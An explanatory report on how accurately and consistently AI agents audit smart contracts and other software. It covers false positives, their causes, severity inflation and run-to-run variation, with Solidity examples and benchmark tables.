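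The model affected precision much more than the scaffold did. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's precision stayed between 8% and 12% in three different scaffolds, while GPT-5.5's precision in Codex was about two and a half times DeepSeek-V4-Pro's when neither used skills. Weaker models reported as many findings as stronger ones, or more. On average, an agent reported about seven findings per repository, although EVMbench tells agents to report only flaws that could cause a loss of funds. A strong model therefore saves its user time mainly because more of its findings are real, rather than because it reports fewer. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception. It reported by far the fewest findings and had nearly the same precision as GPT-5.5 without skills, but it found only 39% of the known flaws, while GPT-5.5 found 66%.

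Skills helped GPT-5.5 find more. In this run, it produced 19 extra findings and 18 extra matches, but that ratio was partly luck, because two repeat runs added many more findings for a similar number of matches. The other models hardly used the skills. Claude Opus 4.8 didn't open one in any of the 40 audits, so the small drop in its precision is probably chance. Differences of a few points between rows are not meaningful either, because GPT-5.5's precision without skills ranged from 29% to 35% over three runs.

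### Dedaub's eight audits

Mansouri's test at Dedaub in autumn 2026 used newer models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. It covered eight old audits: those of the six Solidity projects, one Move project and one project on the TON blockchain. Dedaub's auditors had found 61 serious bugs in these projects, which he defines as medium severity or above. For each audit, he took each agent's ten most severe findings. A language model matched them against the human report, and Dedaub's staff checked any that the agent had rated medium or higher.

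Of each ten findings, an average of 4.5 were bugs in the human report and another 1.1 were serious bugs that Dedaub's auditors had missed, so at least 56% were real. Checking the findings against the human report alone would have put precision at 45%, because the new bugs would have counted as false alarms. Across the eight projects, the agents found 16 serious bugs that the auditors had missed, two of high severity and 14 of medium severity.

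Mansouri describes the remaining 4.4 findings out of ten as low-severity or informational, according to the agents' own ratings. Some may be false, but many could be correct observations about small matters. Taken literally, his description would mean that every finding an agent rated medium or higher was real. That would be remarkable, but he doesn't give a count of false findings, so it's safer to treat the accuracy of the remaining findings as unknown.

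The single agent's average of 4.5 matches per audit also cannot consist entirely of different serious bugs, because all the agents together found 32 of the 61, or four per audit. Some of its matches must have been minor items from the human report, or several findings about the same bug.

Mansouri had run a similar test in June, but he reports the change since then only for recall, so we can't tell whether the share of false findings rose or fell. On the six Solidity projects, the typical agent's recall roughly doubled, as did the plain model's. The best purpose-built agent went from finding 40% of the serious bugs to 60%, and the agents together went from 59% to 73%. On the Move project, the agents' combined total rose from 3 of 28 serious bugs to 9. Together, the agents missed only two of the eight critical bugs and three of the 14 high-severity ones, but 24 of the 39 rated medium.

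The sample is small. Each of the 61 bugs changes the recall figures by more than one and a half percentage points, and the sample includes only one Move project and one TON project. The audits also date from before Dedaub used AI, so the test compares people working alone with AI working alone. Mansouri examined only the ten findings the agents considered most severe, so his figures don't apply to the rest of a long report.

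The newest models have also produced long lists of findings on ordinary software. Mitchell (2026) reported in November, in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*, that the firm Echo ran Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 on three open-source projects. The models generated 446 findings, which Echo cut to 121 distinct potential issues. The 325 it removed were not all false, since they included repeats, unreachable problems and documented behaviour. Precision could therefore be much higher than 121 out of 446, or lower if some of the 121 are wrong.

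### Which figures can be compared

Measured precision rose from 4% in 2023 to 56% in late 2026, but most of that 14-fold increase could come from differences between the tests rather than from better AI auditors.

Precision depends on how many flaws there are to find. In Susan and colleagues' test, half the contracts were vulnerable, and DeepSeek Chat's precision with neutral names was 52% even though it could hardly tell vulnerable contracts from safe ones. In the 2026 replication, GPT-4 was far better at telling contracts with a flaw from those without it, but the test was harder and its precision was only 24%.

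The false positive rate doesn't have this problem, but it depends on what counts as one safe item. GPT-4's 36% applies to one type of flaw in one contract. Asked about nine types of flaw in a contract that has none of them, it would raise about three false alarms on average. The 80% in the October experiment is the share of whole contracts in which the model flagged anything, so an auditor with the lower of these two rates could easily raise more false alarms.

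The figures for open-ended audits differ in who checked the findings and which ones they checked. GPT-5.5's 33% on EVMbench covers everything it reported, but only serious flaws in the answer key count as correct, even if the other flaws it reported are real. Mansouri's 56% covers only the top of each agent's list, and newly discovered and minor bugs count as correct. SRLabs' estimate that 80% of findings were false is close to EVMbench's results for Claude Opus 4.8, but people at SRLabs had rejected those findings, whereas most of Opus's unmatched findings were only missing from the answer key.

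Comparisons within a single test are much safer. GPT-5.5 was more precise than DeepSeek-V4-Pro on the same 40 repositories, under the same rules, by a margin far too large to be due to chance. Mansouri's agents found more bugs from the same set in autumn than in June. To find out whether precision has also improved, someone would have to run old and new models on the same unfamiliar code and have people check every finding.

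## Why do models report vulnerabilities that are not there?

Many false findings start from something real in the code, such as a payment that a contract makes before it updates a balance, from which the model draws the wrong conclusion. The model may recognise a dangerous pattern without working out what the code does, lack a file it needs to check the finding, or apply a rule that Solidity doesn't have. It may also assume that an attacker has powers no outsider has, or report a deliberate choice as an error. A prompt that pushes the model to find something can make all of these mistakes more likely.

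### Recognising a pattern without following the code

Susan, Arusoaie and Lucanu (2025), in *Validating Solidity Code Defects using Symbolic and Concrete Execution*, give an example that fooled several popular models. Slightly simplified, it is a withdrawal function like this one:

```solidity
function withdraw() external {
    uint256 amount = balances[msg.sender];
    payable(msg.sender).transfer(amount);
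    balances[msg.sender] = 0;
}
```

The function sends the money before it sets the balance to zero, the order that makes reentrancy possible. But Solidity's `transfer` gives the recipient only 2,300 units of gas. Gas is the unit in which Ethereum charges for computation, and a call that runs out of it fails. To steal anything, the recipient would have to call `withdraw` again within that limit, and the second withdrawal would have to send money, which alone uses 9,000 gas. The attack therefore fails and the whole transaction is undone.

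The models flagged the function anyway, as did Slither, the rule-based scanner. When the researchers questioned Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, its justification was that 2,300 gas is enough to call a function. That may be enough for a function that uses very little gas, but it isn't enough for a second withdrawal. Mythril, a tool that works through the possible paths of execution, correctly cleared the contract.

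An auditor could still reasonably suggest swapping the last two lines, because Ethereum's developers have changed gas prices before and could do so again. But that would be advice about good practice, whereas the models reported a vulnerability. The contract also has a real bug that Susan and colleagues don't mention. Its deposit function overwrites the customer's balance instead of adding to it, so someone who deposits 5 ether and then 1 ether has a recorded balance of 1 ether.

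Chen and colleagues found similar errors when they examined GPT-4's false alarms one by one. In one example, a developer had commented out an unsafe addition and written a safe version below it. The comment has no effect when the contract runs, but it can still lead the model to report an overflow. The model also flagged code inside conditions that can never be true. And it treated the absence of a common safeguard as a flaw. For example, it reported a possible overflow because a contract didn't use SafeMath, a library that checks arithmetic, even though the contract did no arithmetic. Function names can also contribute, since models in the paired-contract test found far fewer defects once the names no longer revealed them.

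Detailed instructions don't always solve this. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Over Parameters*, gave GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, a correct procedure for finding a rounding flaw. It skipped some steps and reported the vulnerable contract as safe. Skipping steps can also cause false alarms. For example, a procedure might say that a price calculated from a contract's current balances can be manipulated unless the contract averages prices over time. A model that checks only the first half of this rule will flag contracts that do use an average.

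### Code that the model hasn't seen

A function's safety can depend on the functions it calls. *Combining GPT and Code-Based Similarity Checking for Effective Smart Contract Vulnerability Detection* (2024) describes a model that examined a single function and found no reentrancy, but warned that there might be some if another function, `_transfer`, called an external contract. The warning was reasonable, but it can become a false alarm if the software around the model records it as a finding and nobody checks `_transfer`.

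The protection can also be in the function that does the calling. Here is another version of the savings contract, without its deposit function:

```solidity
contract Savings {
    mapping(address => uint256) balances;
    bool locked;

    modifier nonReentrant() {
        require(!locked);
        locked = true;
        _;
        locked = false;
    }

    function withdraw() external nonReentrant {
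        _payOut(msg.sender);
    }

    function _payOut(address user) internal {
        uint256 amount = balances[user];
        (bool ok, ) = user.call{value: amount}("");
        require(ok);
        balances[user] = 0;
    }
}
```

On its own, `_payOut` looks like a textbook case of reentrancy. It sends money before it updates the balance, and it uses `call`, which doesn't have the 2,300-gas limit. But the word `internal` means that nobody can call it from outside the contract. The only way to reach it is through `withdraw`, which carries a lock. An attack would go like this:

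1. The attacker's contract calls `withdraw`, which sets `locked` to true.
2. `_payOut` sends the money, and this triggers the attacker's code.
3. The attacker's code calls `withdraw` again. Because `locked` is still true, this call fails.
4. If the attacker's code ignores the failure, the first withdrawal finishes normally and sets the balance to zero. If it doesn't, the payment fails too, and the contract cancels everything.

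The attacker gets the money at most once in either case. A model that sees only `_payOut` can't know this.

The 2024 paper proposes that if function A calls function B, the model should examine B first. This helps when the missing information is in B. In the savings contract, however, the model would still judge `_payOut` before it had seen the lock in `withdraw`. The detector that Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Tailored Prompts, Targeted Protection* has a similar gap. It gives GPT-4 the function under examination, its modifiers and the functions it calls, but not the functions that call it. An agent can search the project for callers, but it may not do so.

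Seeing the lock isn't enough to judge the finding either. Suppose the savings contract also had an unlocked function that let customers transfer their balance to one another. An attacker with 10 ether could call `withdraw`, receive the money and, before the balance changed, transfer the recorded 10 ether to an accomplice. The contract would then set the attacker's balance to zero, but the accomplice could still withdraw 10 ether, for a total of 20. The previously false finding would now be true, although `_payOut` and its lock were unchanged.

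*Reentrancy Detection in the Age of LLMs* (2026) includes small test contracts for such cases. Thirteen have a guard and a risk of reentrancy within a single function, and eight of those are vulnerable despite the guard. Another thirteen involve reentrancy across several functions, and eight of those are also vulnerable. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, tell the model in their prompt that a function with a `nonReentrant` modifier is not vulnerable. That rule would prevent many false alarms, but a model that followed it strictly would miss the theft through the transfer function.

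### Rules that don't apply

Some false findings come from a mistaken belief about Solidity or Ethereum. The standard example is the assumption that arithmetic still wraps around in Solidity 0.8, which led to one of the false entries in EVMbench's answer key. A model that applies this old rule will report overflows that can't happen.

The old rule is easy to learn because so much material still reflects it. According to *Logic Meets Magic* (2025), most contracts in SmartBugs Curated use Solidity 0.4, where the absence of SafeMath is a reason to suspect an overflow. The paper also quotes a model that correctly cleared a contract because it used version 0.8.2, so models can apply the new rule. But that rule has exceptions, because developers can switch off the overflow checks with an `unchecked` block, and converting a number to a type too small to hold it still truncates it without an error.

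Chen and colleagues found a related error. In their example, a deposit function adds `msg.value`, the amount the caller has sent, to the caller's balance. GPT-4 reported a possible overflow, but nobody could send enough ether to cause one. All the ether in circulation comes to about 10<sup>26</sup> wei, its smallest unit, while an ordinary Solidity integer can hold about 10<sup>77</sup>. GPT-4 was right that arithmetic in this old version of Solidity wraps around on overflow, but wrong about what the variable could contain.

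### Attackers who already have the keys

Many contracts have an administrator who can pause them or change their settings. An auditor might report that whoever steals the administrator's key could send all the fees to their own account. This is true of almost any contract with such a function, and it doesn't show that the code is wrong. Hu and colleagues list unrealistic attacks, such as those that rely on leaked keys, as one of three main sources of false positives from language models, alongside hallucination and missing context. They don't estimate how common each one is.

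Human auditors do report excessive administrator power, though. Zhang and colleagues collected 31,165 findings from professional audits, and 4,341 of them, about 14%, concerned centralisation, meaning that privileged accounts had too much control. It was by far the largest of the 13 categories they studied. Whether such a finding is valid depends on what the project has promised its users, which a model can't work out from the code alone. If the published trust assumptions state that a committee controls the key and that users must trust it, the finding adds nothing. If the project claims that nobody can touch users' deposits, the same finding could be the most important one in the report.

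Models can also report false vulnerabilities because people give them the wrong assumptions. In the Ethereum contest that *SPECA* describes, the organisers rejected 37 of the team's 54 submissions, 21 of them because of a mistake about whom to trust. Every Ethereum node runs one program that agrees on the order of blocks with other nodes and another that executes transactions. The team instructed the model to distrust what the execution program sent, but the contest's rules treated that program as trustworthy. The model therefore reported ways a malicious execution program could cause harm, and the organisers rejected them all. Team members spent about 10 minutes checking each report and another 30 on each one they submitted, but evidently didn't catch the mistake.

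In a later version, the team wrote down how far the system should trust each source of data. Kamba, Murakami and Sannai (2026), in *Beyond Code Reasoning*, tested this version on code from the same contest, and it still made mistakes of this kind. They traced 16 of its false positives in detail and attributed eight to confusion about trust. In some of these, the system again treated the protected channel between the two programs as if an attacker could write to it.

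### Deliberate choices reported as bugs

The savings contract might round every interest payment down, so a customer who has earned 10.7 units receives 10. An auditor could report this as a loss of customers' money. The developers probably did it on purpose, because rounding up would let the contract pay out more than it had. The code looks the same whether the rounding was deliberate or careless, so the auditor needs the documentation or some knowledge of how such contracts normally work to tell which it was.

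In an example from Chen and colleagues, one function moves tokens and cancels the transaction if anything goes wrong. A second function calls the first and ignores its return value, `true`. GPT-4 tends to report an unchecked return value, since ignoring the result of a transfer is often dangerous. Here the value can only be `true`, because any failure cancels the transaction before the function returns. The developers had put the checks in one place to keep the code simple.

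Some "false" findings also reflect disagreement among experts about what an audit should report. Kamba and colleagues ran their system on C and C++ programs as well, using a benchmark with five disputed bugs. One was in memcached, a widely used program for storing data temporarily, which failed to release some memory. Both places that call the faulty code shut the program down immediately afterwards, and the operating system then recovers the memory. Whether a reviewer would report this depends on whether they want tidy code or care only about attacks. The system rejected all five disputed bugs when it used the model DeepSeek R1, but accepted four with Claude Sonnet 4 and one with the newer Sonnet 4.5.

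### Prompts that push for a finding

If the user tells a model to find vulnerabilities, an empty report looks like a failure. Kamba and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that this matters. In early experiments they told the model to look for bugs, and 88% of its findings were false. They then gave it specific security requirements, one at a time, and asked it to prove that the code met each one. It reported a problem only when the proof failed. With this method, 44 of its 102 findings (43%) in the main experiment were false before any filtering.

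Some of this improvement probably came from the new framing, but the comparison doesn't isolate its effect. The new prompts also gave the model detailed requirements. Kamba and colleagues don't report the number of findings in the early experiments or whether the early and later experiments used the same code.

Narrower questions may help too. In *Logic Meets Magic*, models raised far fewer false alarms when asked about one type of vulnerability at a time. However, the researchers counted a refusal to answer as correct if the contract didn't have the flaw, which could make the improvement look larger than it was. GPT-4 also still raised many false alarms when David and colleagues asked it narrow questions. Asking for a minimum number of findings, as Sherlock's prompt did, seems riskier.

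There is much less evidence about the role of training. Developers often train models on ratings of their answers, and raters who can't check a finding may prefer a confident report to one that finds nothing. Training models to score well on a benchmark that measures only recall could have a similar effect. Both ideas are plausible, but none of the studies described so far tested them on smart-contract auditors. Not all models tend to answer yes, either. RWKV-7 raised few false alarms in Iuliano and colleagues' test, but it missed most of the real flaws.

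### Which causes are most common?

Chen and colleagues sorted 375 of GPT-4's false positives by cause.

| Cause | False positives | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Misunderstood the meaning of a variable or function | 191 | 51% |
| Gave too much weight to standard safeguards | 124 | 33% |
| Flagged code that never runs | 45 | 12% |
| Treated comments as code | 11 | 3% |
| Other | 4 | 1% |

The largest group appears to be what the paper elsewhere calls "development intent bias", which includes the errors about `msg.value` and the ignored return value. The paper also claims that most false positives came from too much attention to safeguards, but by its own count only a third did.

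The design of the test affects these proportions. The contracts averaged about 100 lines, and the model received each one in full, so it rarely lacked a file. The prompt also named types of flaw that standard safeguards address, such as overflow and missing access checks. A test on a large project would probably produce more errors involving missing context and trust.

The SPECA project's results are from much larger software. Of the 37 rejected submissions in its contest, 21 involved the mistake about trust, eight were duplicates or already known, five came from faulty reasoning, and three were outside the contest's scope. The 11 duplicate, already known or out-of-scope reports may have described the code correctly. The mistake about trust accounts for 21 of the other 26, or 81%, but a single bad assumption in the prompts caused all 21, so this figure is weak evidence of how often a model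 would make the mistake by itself.

The later experiment had 44 false positives. Kamba and colleagues claim that all of them had one of three causes, but they traced only 16. They attributed eight to confusion about trust, six to misreading the code and two to misinterpreting the specification. SPECA's *Results at a glance*, a page on the project's website, sorts all 44. The largest group is 12 disagreements about the specification or about design choices, so there must be at least four groups. Confusion about trust accounted for half of the 16 traced false positives, but it can account for at most 12 of the 44, or 27%, unless the website splits it across several groups. The traced sample was probably not typical.

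These tests all suggest that misreading individual lines is a smaller problem than misunderstanding what the code is for, which parties are trusted and what the developers intended. Better models should still help. On the C and C++ programs, Kamba and colleagues' system reached 73% precision with DeepSeek R1 and 89% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. But that test covered only three kinds of memory error, which depend much less on the developers' intentions than a financial contract's rules do.

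### Hallucination and over-flagging

Most of the causes above lead to over-flagging, where the model reports code that a lock, a gas limit or a trusted administrator makes safe. Invented functions lead to hallucinated findings, and so do wrong language rules, because the attack then depends on something that Solidity doesn't do. The developers of the audit tool LLMBugScanner estimate that about 10% of models' outputs are hallucinated.

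Chen and colleagues' categories can't provide a second estimate because they don't separate invented code from real code that the model misjudged. Their group of false positives about safeguards, for example, includes both errors. A model that reports an overflow in a contract that does no arithmetic has invented the operation that is supposed to overflow. One that warns that anyone can call a deposit function has described the function correctly but misjudged whether that is dangerous.

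One kind of error can also lead to the other. Gemini 2.5 Flash over-flagged a real function, then made a false statement about gas to defend its answer. Kamba and colleagues describe something similar in their system, where an overly broad requirement and a failure to find the relevant code can combine to produce a confident but wrong finding. A fluent explanation of an attack is therefore weak evidence that the attack works.

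### Why severity is inflated

A model can find a real defect and still exaggerate its consequences. Severity depends on how much an attacker could take, what the attack would cost and who could carry it out, and models often lack these facts or get them wrong.

Suppose the savings contract has a rounding error that gives each customer one extra wei per withdrawal. A model might report that an attacker can drain the contract by withdrawing repeatedly. But each withdrawal uses thousands of units of gas, which cost at least one wei each, so the attacker would spend thousands of wei to gain one. On those facts the finding is minor, but an auditor can't dismiss every rounding error this way, since the theft from Balancer relied on one. To rate the finding correctly, the auditor has to work out whether an attacker can make the error larger or repeat it cheaply.

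Severity can also depend on facts outside the code. In the Ethereum contest, a bug counted as medium only if it could affect more than 5% of the network, and as high only if more than a third. The same crash could be high in a widely used program and low in one with few users. All 17 of the SPECA team's accepted findings were real, but 16 were rated informational and one low.

There is little direct evidence of how often models overrate their findings. Kamba and colleagues' review stage downgraded eight of 102 findings, and five of those eight described something real. Instructions may lead models to overrate findings. Agents in EVMbench are told to report only flaws that threaten funds, so an agent that finds a smaller defect must leave it out or describe it as a way to steal money. People overrate findings too, as OpenZeppelin's review of EVMbench's answer key showed.

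## Why do two audits of the same code give different answers?

A conventional scanner such as Slither applies fixed rules, so two scans of the same files produce the same findings. A language model writes its report one short piece of text at a time, usually choosing each piece partly at random. Even with this randomness turned off, the servers that run the model can introduce small differences. An agent can magnify these differences, because what it reads first affects where it looks next. Companies also update their models, and auditors change tools and settings, so a second audit may not use the same setup as the first.

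### Choosing words at random

To write each token, a model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software running it picks one. Suppose a model has just written that the savings contract's withdrawal function sends money before it updates the balance. The next word might be "but", with a probability of 60%, leading into a sentence about the lock, or "so", with a probability of 40%, leading into a description of an attack. A random draw decides between them. Because the model calculates every later token from all the text so far, including its own, it is likely to justify the attack if "so" is drawn.

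A setting called the temperature controls how much chance affects the choice of each token. The software raises each token's probability to the power of 1 divided by the temperature, then rescales the results so that they add up to 100%. A temperature of 1 changes nothing. At 0.7, probabilities of 60% and 40% become 64% and 36%, and at 0.2 they become 88% and 12%. At zero, the software always takes the most probable token.

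Hu and colleagues set the temperature of their auditing pipeline, Heimdallr, to 0.7 because some variety in a model's output can help it find obscure bugs. Unstable results are therefore partly a side effect of a deliberate choice.

Most random draws affect only the wording. Ten choices between two equally likely words allow 1,024 different texts, all of which could contain the same findings. Findings change when a draw falls where the model assigns similar probabilities to calling the code safe and calling it unsafe.

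### Differences that remain at temperature zero

Language models often give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero, a setting that should make the answers identical. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab asked the open model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero to "Tell me about Richard Feynman". The model gave 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

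The differences start with rounding. Computers store a model's numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can affect the result. For example, adding 0.1 to 10<sup>20</sup> and then subtracting 10<sup>20</sup> gives 0, because the 0.1 is too small to register, but subtracting 10<sup>20</sup> from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A model performs a huge number of additions, and doing them in a different order can shift the final probabilities slightly. This matters only when two tokens are almost tied, because the shift can then change which one ranks first.

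An auditor's results can depend on how many other people are using the service. Servers process many users' requests together in batches. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, and it affects how the chip divides up its sums. Many engineers instead blame the chip's parallel cores, which may finish in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab found that this isn't the main cause, because a server that processes exactly the same set of requests twice gets exactly the same results.

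The lab rewrote the calculations so that the order of addition stayed the same for any batch size, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. In a separate test with a smaller model, this change increased the time for 1,000 short answers from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a faster version of the fix for SGLang, a program for running models on servers. This version slows the model by about 34% on average.

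The Feynman test doesn't show how often an audit's findings would change, since its 80 differently worded biographies may contain much the same facts. But an audit is far longer than a 1,000-token biography, so it has many more places where near-ties can occur. Even if repeated audits gave identical answers, those answers might not be good, and changing one comment in the code could still produce a different report.

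### How early choices steer an audit

An agent makes many more decisions than a model that answers a single question. Suppose the savings contract belongs to a project with 40 files. In one run, the agent opens the interest calculation first, notices odd rounding and spends most of its effort following the numbers through other files. In another, it opens the price feed first and never looks closely at the interest calculation. The two reports could differ completely even if the model would judge any given function the same way each time.

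Gao and colleagues recorded an audit of the Taiko project in which an agent started with a general auditing skill, then opened guidance on tokens, rounding, proxies and bridges between blockchains, choosing each in response to the code it had just reached. An agent that reached the files in a different order could have opened different guidance, or run out of time before it checked the rounding.

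More direct evidence comes from ordinary software. *The History Is the Detector* (Wu, Eykholt and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from IBM Research that uses fixed rules to pick out places in a program that might be vulnerable. Agents then judge these places in small batches. The researchers ran the system ten times on Pillow, a Python image library, using GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. Each run examined the same 8,115 places in the same 1,345 batches, so only the agents' judgement could vary.

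The agents reached the same verdict in all ten runs on 93% of the places. On 509 places, some runs reported a bug and others a false positive. These places were concentrated in just 153 batches, and verdicts in the same batch tended to flip together (correlation 0.71). Verdicts in different batches were unrelated. The agents seem to have judged each batch as a whole, so one change in reasoning could add or remove several findings.

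Wu and colleagues also ran OpenAI's Codex security tool on Pillow ten times, and its findings recurred much less often. They attribute the difference to how the two systems divide up the work. The comparison is only rough because the tools report findings at different stages.

### Equal scores, different findings

Gao and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 without skills three times on EVMbench, under identical settings.

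| Run | Known flaws found, of 120 | Findings reported | Share of prize money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79 | 274 | 49.7% |
| 2 | 79 | 242 | 64.3% |
| 3 | 78 | 226 | 56.1% |

Recall barely changed between audits, but the number of findings that matched nothing in the answer key ranged from 148 to 195, so how much a human reviewer had to check varied a lot.

The prize money shows that the runs also differed in which known flaws they found. Runs 1 and 2 each found 79 of the 120 flaws in the answer key, but those in run 2 were worth about $32,000 more, out of roughly $218,000 for the whole key. A few valuable flaws could account for that gap, so it doesn't show how many flaws differed. With 79 flaws each out of 120, the two lists must share at least 38, and they can share at most 78 because they aren't identical.

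A simple model shows how much an equal score can conceal. Suppose an auditor has an even chance of finding each of 120 flaws, and each run is independent of the others. On average, two runs would produce these results:

| | Share of all flaws | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Found by both runs | 1/4 | 30 |
| Found only by the first | 1/4 | 30 |
| Found only by the second | 1/4 | 30 |
| Found by neither | 1/4 | 30 |

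Each run finds 60 of the 120 real flaws, a recall of 50%. Together they find 90, or 75%, but only a third of those 90 appear in both reports, so half of the real flaws in each report are missing from the other.

If two audits each find any given flaw independently with probability *p*, the expected overlap, meaning the share of all flaws found that appear in both reports, is about *p* / (2 − *p*). The overlap is 49% at a recall of 66% and 82% at a recall of 90%, so even an auditor with 90% recall would report a somewhat different set of flaws each time.

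Some real flaws are easier to find than others, however, which makes audits more consistent. Suppose the auditor always finds 40 of the 120 flaws, finds another 40 half the time and never finds the last 40. Its recall is still 50%, but two runs would typically share 50 of the 70 flaws they find between them, an overlap of 71%. If it always found the same 60 and never the others, the overlap would be 100%. If runs are independent, an auditor with 50% recall can therefore have an average overlap anywhere from 33% to 100%.

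GPT-5.5 is probably well above the minimum. If it had a 66% chance of finding each flaw, its total would typically move up or down by about five from run to run, but it found 79, 79 and 78. This suggests that many flaws are either easy for it or too hard for it, though three runs could also land this close together by luck.

### Studies that measure overlap

Wu and colleagues scanned Pillow ten times. Each scan produced between 125 and 147 findings, but the ten together produced 243 different ones. Only 56 appeared in all ten scans, and 55 appeared in just one. On average, a second scan added 32 new findings to the first scan's roughly 134, so two scans shared about 102 of 166 findings, or 61%.

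These were unconfirmed findings, so some of the variation may come from false alarms that appear in one scan and not another. But the scans also reported real flaws inconsistently. Pillow's developers have since disclosed and fixed 21 vulnerabilities in the version the researchers scanned, and five of them were among the 8,115 places the agents judged. The ten scans together reported four of the five, while a typical scan reported one.

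Snyk, which sells a rule-based code scanner, did a similar test with five set-ups of Anthropic's Claude models. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) ran each set-up five times on ten small JavaScript applications and compared the results with those of Snyk's scanner.

| | Matched the scanner | Did not match |
|---|---|---|
| Different findings, all set-ups | 158 | 161 |
| Appeared in all five runs | 134 (85%) | 22 (14%) |

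About half of the unmatched findings, 80 of 161, appeared in only one run. The scoring exaggerates the difference in how often real flaws and false alarms seem to recur. A finding matched the scanner if it named the same type of vulnerability, even in a different place. An unmatched finding counted as a repeat only if it also gave the same file and line, so one reported a line lower in the next run counted as new.

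A finding could appear in every run and still be false. In one application, all 25 runs of the Claude models reported a vulnerability in a function that appeared to send a user's input to a database, which would let an attacker insert commands. The function only logged the text and returned an empty list. In another application, all 25 runs reported a database flaw that Snyk's scanner had missed, and Tal and colleagues think that flaw is probably real.

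A model can also miss the same flaws every time. At high effort, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same results in every run on the largest application, and it always missed all the flaws that let an attacker reach files outside the intended folder. The models also varied widely in their unmatched findings. At medium effort, Opus 4.6 produced five, all of which appeared in more than one run, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced 60, of which 37 appeared only once.

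Results were worse in *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026), which tested models three times each on web plugins with known flaws. No model was fully consistent. Gemini came close, but the paper compared the other models' results to a coin flip.

### Heimdallr's stability test

Hu and colleagues ran a small test of stability before they evaluated Heimdallr. They audited one randomly chosen project three times with each model and compared the reports using Sentence-BERT, a program that converts text into numbers so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. For critical and high-severity findings, the similarity between runs was above 0.95 out of a maximum of 1. Minor findings varied slightly more. The differences between runs were not statistically significant (Friedman test, p = 0.56). Hu and colleagues concluded that a single run was enough for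 the rest of their experiments.

One project is too little evidence for that conclusion. It may have contained only a few severe flaws, or ones that were easy to find. Three runs are also too few to reveal moderate instability. An auditor that misses a particular flaw one time in five will still find it in all three runs about half the time.

The measurements could also miss differences between runs. Two reports of reentrancy in different functions would use nearly the same language, so they could score as very similar even though they describe different bugs. The Friedman test probably compared the first, second and third runs across the models. If so, it could only detect a consistent pattern, such as the second run usually being better than the first. There is no reason to expect such a pattern from repeated runs under the same conditions, however much their findings vary.

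Few researchers repeat their runs. Most of Gao and colleagues' results come from single runs because of the cost, and Mansouri ran each of his agents once.

### Changing the model, the scaffold or the settings

An auditing service can also switch models between two scans without its customers noticing, and this can change the results greatly. When Wu and colleagues gave the same 8,115 places in Pillow to other models, GPT-5.5 reported 127 findings and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported eight.

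Peng and colleagues studied such changes on EVMbench. Its creators had tested 14 configurations, mostly pairing each model with its own developer's scaffold, so a difference between two models might have come from the scaffolds. Peng and colleagues expanded this to 26 configurations, using four model families (Claude, GPT, Gemini and GLM) and three scaffolds (Claude Code, Codex and the open-source OpenCode). They ran the tests in late February and early March 2026. The best configuration, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, found 57 of the 120 flaws.

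A new version of a model made the biggest difference. Gemini 3 Pro found 20 flaws, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, released three months later, found 42. Peng and colleagues also warn that a model's name isn't always a reliable guide to which model is running. They used the models through OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many providers, and cite research in which some third-party providers appeared to supply different models from the ones they advertised.

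To isolate the effect of the scaffold, they ran the same model at the same setting in its developer's scaffold and in OpenCode.

| Model and reasoning effort | Flaws found, developer's scaffold | Flaws found, OpenCode |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 43 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32 | 35 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, low | 33 | 35 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, medium | 26 | 29 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, high | 27 | 33 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, extra high | 30 | 28 |

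OpenCode did better in five of the six comparisons, by up to six flaws, or 5 percentage points. But these were mostly single runs, and if the scaffold made no difference, OpenCode would still win at least five of six comparisons about 11% of the time. Gao and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro detected a similar number of flaws in each of the same three scaffolds.

The table also shows the effect of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model can reason before it answers. In its developer's scaffold, GPT-5.3-Codex found the most flaws at the lowest effort. The older GPT-5.2 improved slightly with more effort, from 29 flaws at low to 34 at high and extra high. When the task was to exploit flaws instead of finding them, GPT-5.2 scored 37.5% at low effort, 16.7% at medium, 23.6% at high and 29.2% at extra high. Peng and colleagues suggest that the model may overthink simple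 attacks. That wouldn't explain why it did worst at medium effort, and the uneven scores could also be due to chance, since each is based on only 24 flaws.

### Rankings on new code

Peng and colleagues also report that the agents ranked differently on EVMbench than on their own set of 22 recent thefts. Gemini 3.1 Pro with custom tools fell from second of 26 configurations on EVMbench to last of the eight tested on the thefts. GLM-5 was second from last on both tests, although they describe it as rising from 25th to seventh. A fairer comparison would rank the same eight configurations on both tests.

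| Configuration | EVMbench flaws found, of 120 | Rank | Thefts whose flaw it found | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57 | 1 | 13 of 20 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with custom tools | 45 | 2 | 6 of 20 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35 | 3 | 11 of 20 | 3 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, low | 33 | 4 | 12 of 22 | 4 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, extra high | 30 | 5 | 11 of 22 | 5 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, high | 27 | 6 | 13 of 22 | 2 |
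| GPT-5.3-Codex, medium | 26 | 7 | 10 of 22 | 6 |
| GLM-5 | 25 | 8 | 9 of 21 | 7 |

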